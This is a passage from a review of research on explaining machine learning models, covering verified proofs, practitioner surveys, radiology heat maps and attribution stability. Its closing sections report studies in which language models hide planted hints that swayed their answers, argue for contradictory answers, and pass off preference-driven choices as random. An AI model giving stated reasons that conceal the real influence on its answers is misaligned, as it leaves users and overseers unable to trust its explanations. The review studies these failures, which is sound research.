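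Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was higher when the understanding was more faithful to the model. These results are the most direct evidence that understanding a network can yield guarantees about it.

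Explaining how the network works made the proof shorter, but the exhaustive proof always gave a tighter bound. Shorter proofs matter because nobody can run a large model on every possible input. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Each small, irregular term does little harm, but it has no short description, so a short proof must allow for all the terms pushing in the worst direction together. Attackers exploit overlaps between features in the same way, by making many small effects add up. A larger network has many more such terms. The method also needs a task whose right answers can be defined exactly, which is possible for finding the largest number in a list but not for recognizing pictures of dogs.

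In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups, a standard test case for interpretability. They turned their explanation of how the networks work into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from other researchers' earlier explanations of such networks alone.

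## Surveys of research and studies of explanations in use

Attacks and proofs show how explanations can fail. Researchers have to observe users and deployed models to learn how often explanations fail in ordinary use and whether the failures matter to anyone. Surveys of the research can also test the claim that work on explanations lacks foundations, a looser version of the argument from missing theory.

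### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They searched the abstracts of papers from six machine learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025 for words such as "explainable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

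| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Deal mainly with theory | 20% |
| Propose a new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
| Define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% |

When Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely at the theoretical work, they found that most of it dealt with side issues.

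They used the language model only to record what papers claim, not to judge their quality. They checked 25 of its more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 69% to 97%. An error rate of 12%, as in this sample, would be larger than the 11% share of papers that the model labeled as having a formal definition. The shares varied little between conferences, but a model that misclassifies papers one year will probably make the same errors in other years.

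The question about definitions was also strict. A paper that precisely defined a narrower goal, such as finding the smallest change that reverses a decision, might count as having no definition. The review doesn't compare the results with other fields, and most machine learning papers may well propose new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that explain a finished model, but only about 25% of the papers were mainly about such methods, while about 50% were mainly about models designed to be interpretable.

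### What users report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked with explanations. Their main results cover the 34 who had used methods for explaining a finished model. Of these, 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eight had never checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. More people chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

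Yet 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, and only one person said explanations had not helped at all. Both results can be true, since someone may find an explanation useful without being able to tell whether it is right. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

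Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points. Even in a random sample of 34, a result of 44.1% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 29% to 61%. This sample wasn't random, and 70.6% of respondents worked in academia, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

### Foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize the field for building explanation methods before deciding what they are for. Someone who uses LIME, for example, has to choose which altered inputs count as local, but nobody has specified what this setting should control in the explanation. The counterfactual explanation is a better example to follow. It gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, so anyone can check it by making the change. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define their goal in this way, state which properties an explanation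 needs, test it with people doing a real task and say what those people could do with it. A heat map that correctly marks a breast lesion, for example, may be of no use to a radiologist who has already found it.

They discuss three opposing views. One is that, because so many current methods are broken, it makes more sense to drop them and explore alternatives than to develop theoretical foundations for them. They reply that foundations are mostly goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones.

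Another objection is that new methods help practitioners now, while foundations may take years to develop. They reply that principles will be more useful in the long run, but this is a prediction, and their own survey partly supports the objection.

The last objection is that deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that rising accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and that explanation research has no such signal. This reply is good for heat maps but weaker for verified explanations, where researchers can measure the number of fixed features and the running time.

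They say that one can sometimes prove that an explanation method has a stated property without a full theory of deep learning, and the foundations they have in mind are not a theory of how networks decide. Their evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the field lacks definitions and tests than to the claim that explanations are fragile because nobody understands networks. A count of papers could not establish that cause, since it does not show what explanations would have been like if the definitions had existed.

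### Heat maps and radiologists

In the survey, the most common way to check an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge. Medical imaging is a good field in which to study this check, because radiologists can mark where a disease is.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard benchmark. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and another group marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree. A heat map scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but in the July 2022 version of the study its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists', and its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% worse. The network scored 0.969 out of 1 at recognising support devices, yet the brightest pixel landed on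 the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the heat map was at fault. If the network had recognised these patients by something else in the picture, a heat map that highlighted that instead would have been accurate.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) asked whether a heat map can warn a doctor that a prediction is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been useful.

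For each flagged finding, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map, E is 1.5. They then calculated the chance that a correct flag scores higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 means that the score is useless. These are the results for the convolutional network:

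| Test site | Heat map (E) | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

False alarms usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct flags. Adding E to a confidence-based detector calibrated at the training hospital raised its score by at most about 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital once confidence was taken into account, so the detector counted concentration as a sign of error, even though concentrated maps went with fewer errors in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%.

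Chapagai and colleagues explain why a plausible map is so little help. In their convolutional network, the map M for a class, before Grad-CAM removes its negative values, satisfies

Σ M(u, v) = HW · (z − b)

where z is the class score, b is a constant and HW is the number of positions in the map. The map therefore spreads out the same evidence that produced the score. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real disease. Their measure is coarse, however, because it ignores where in the chest the map points. They also did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

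Here the explanations looked normal even when the predictions were wrong. This is nearly the opposite of the fault in the attack experiments, where an attacker makes the explanation look strange without changing the prediction. Both networks also passed the weight-randomisation test, so their maps depended on what the networks had learned. A hospital could therefore use maps that pass this test, never face an attacker, and still miss most of the errors it hoped the maps would reveal.

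Even close agreement with experts does not make a heat map faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a set of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. A radiologist would approve of a map that highlights the tumour, but a network trained on these scans might rely partly on what lies outside it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a comparison of heat maps for breast MRI, likewise concludes that clinical plausibility cannot show how good an explanation is.

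Radiologists are often unimpressed by heat maps offered as explanations. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, one radiologist rated 150 heat maps from an older kind of network on three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that none of seven radiologists agreed that the heat maps they saw were specific.

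### Heat maps from retrained models

A hospital that retrains its network may get different explanations for the same patients. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured this on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random seed, and compared the maps from 12 attribution methods. All the networks were accurate, but for most methods the average correlation between maps from different seeds was only 0.41 to 0.65. The lowest average was 0.29, for Guided Grad-CAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad.

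SmoothGrad's lead is partly suspect because its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues randomised all the weights. Some of its consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat. But SmoothGrad also did best on a test of faithfulness. Disturbing the 30% of each recording that it ranked highest reduced the tested network's performance to chance, while disturbing the 30% that Grad-CAM ranked highest barely hurt performance.

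Arends and colleagues suggest that different seeds lead to different but equally good solutions. This is plausible, though the correlations alone can't confirm it. Anders and colleagues proved that two models can have very different gradients while giving the same output on all real data, so a changed map doesn't necessarily mean that the new network responds differently to real patients.

Other studies find more stability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent across ten seeds in networks that judge how authentic an image looks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that statistics based on whole regions of an image stayed stable across seeds, although single maps can vary. By contrast, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*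 reports that five training runs on chest X-rays, identical except for their starting weights, produced maps that differed substantially in how well they overlapped with experts' markings. The rate of instability depends on the data, the method and how finely one compares the maps.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how much the choice of explanation method matters. They compared heat maps from two stages of training for 2,430 chest X-rays that three networks had classified correctly at both stages. They scored each pair of maps by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that either highlights.

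| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by one method and DenseNet201 by the other, so a company could make its product look more stable by reporting only the more favourable result. The networks also improved between the two stages, so some of the maps probably should have changed. Elangovan and Ting tried to rule this out by using only images that the networks had classified correctly throughout, but a network can give the same correct answer using different features.

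### Reasons that leave out the cause

Most people who use AI today see explanations written by a language model, not heat maps. The model gives its reasons in its answer or in its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. To test these reasons, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B but its reasons don't mention the hint, the researchers count the reasons as unfaithful.

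*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, often left out the hint. For some kinds of hint, their reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time. It also recounts the results of *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested newer models with public weights. In that study, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Three of the models almost never acknowledged it in their answers:

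| Model | Chain of thought acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who reads only the answers would almost never learn that a hint had played a part.

These rates depend heavily on how one measures them. The figures of 87.5% and 28.6% come from counting keywords, which can include cases where a model mentions a hint in order to reject it. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) finds that the result also changes with where and how the model receives the cue.

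Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which advanced models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that were supposed to choose activities at random favoured the ones they preferred, and usually presented the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness. These models leave out the real influence without any attacker, whereas Slack and colleagues deliberately hid what drove a classifier's decisions.

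*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That trend has to level off, since at that rate a model that succeeds 40% of the time would reach 100% after five doublings. The test measures how well a model can predict its own behaviour, which is different from reporting what influenced a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites earlier evidence that larger models' chains of thought may be less faithful.

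### Asking in other words

Rewording a question often changes a language model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several wordings of the same questions, and in the worst case 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting answers. This is a lack of robustness in the model, and when the answer changes, the reasons for it should usually change too.

Testing an explanation separately from the answer requires holding the answer fixed. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. When the prompt changed but the decision did not, the models often gave conflicting accounts of what would have reversed the decision. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) asked models why a text was or wasn't toxic, then questioned them again about their reasons.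 Only the largest model, Llama-70B, could uphold its reasons.

Some of this variation would occur without any rewording, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against judging faithfulness from a single run. It also points out that asking for an explanation may change the decision the model is supposed to explain.

A model can also repeat the same wrong reason every time. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests for this by comparing models' stated reasons with their behaviour. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models recommended financial or other advisors to clients, or decided whether a user's prompt needed further review, and named the three factors that had mattered most. The researchers then changed those factors, and others the models had not named, to see which affected the decision. Such a test can identify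 what a decision depended on, but not why training produced a model that gives other reasons.
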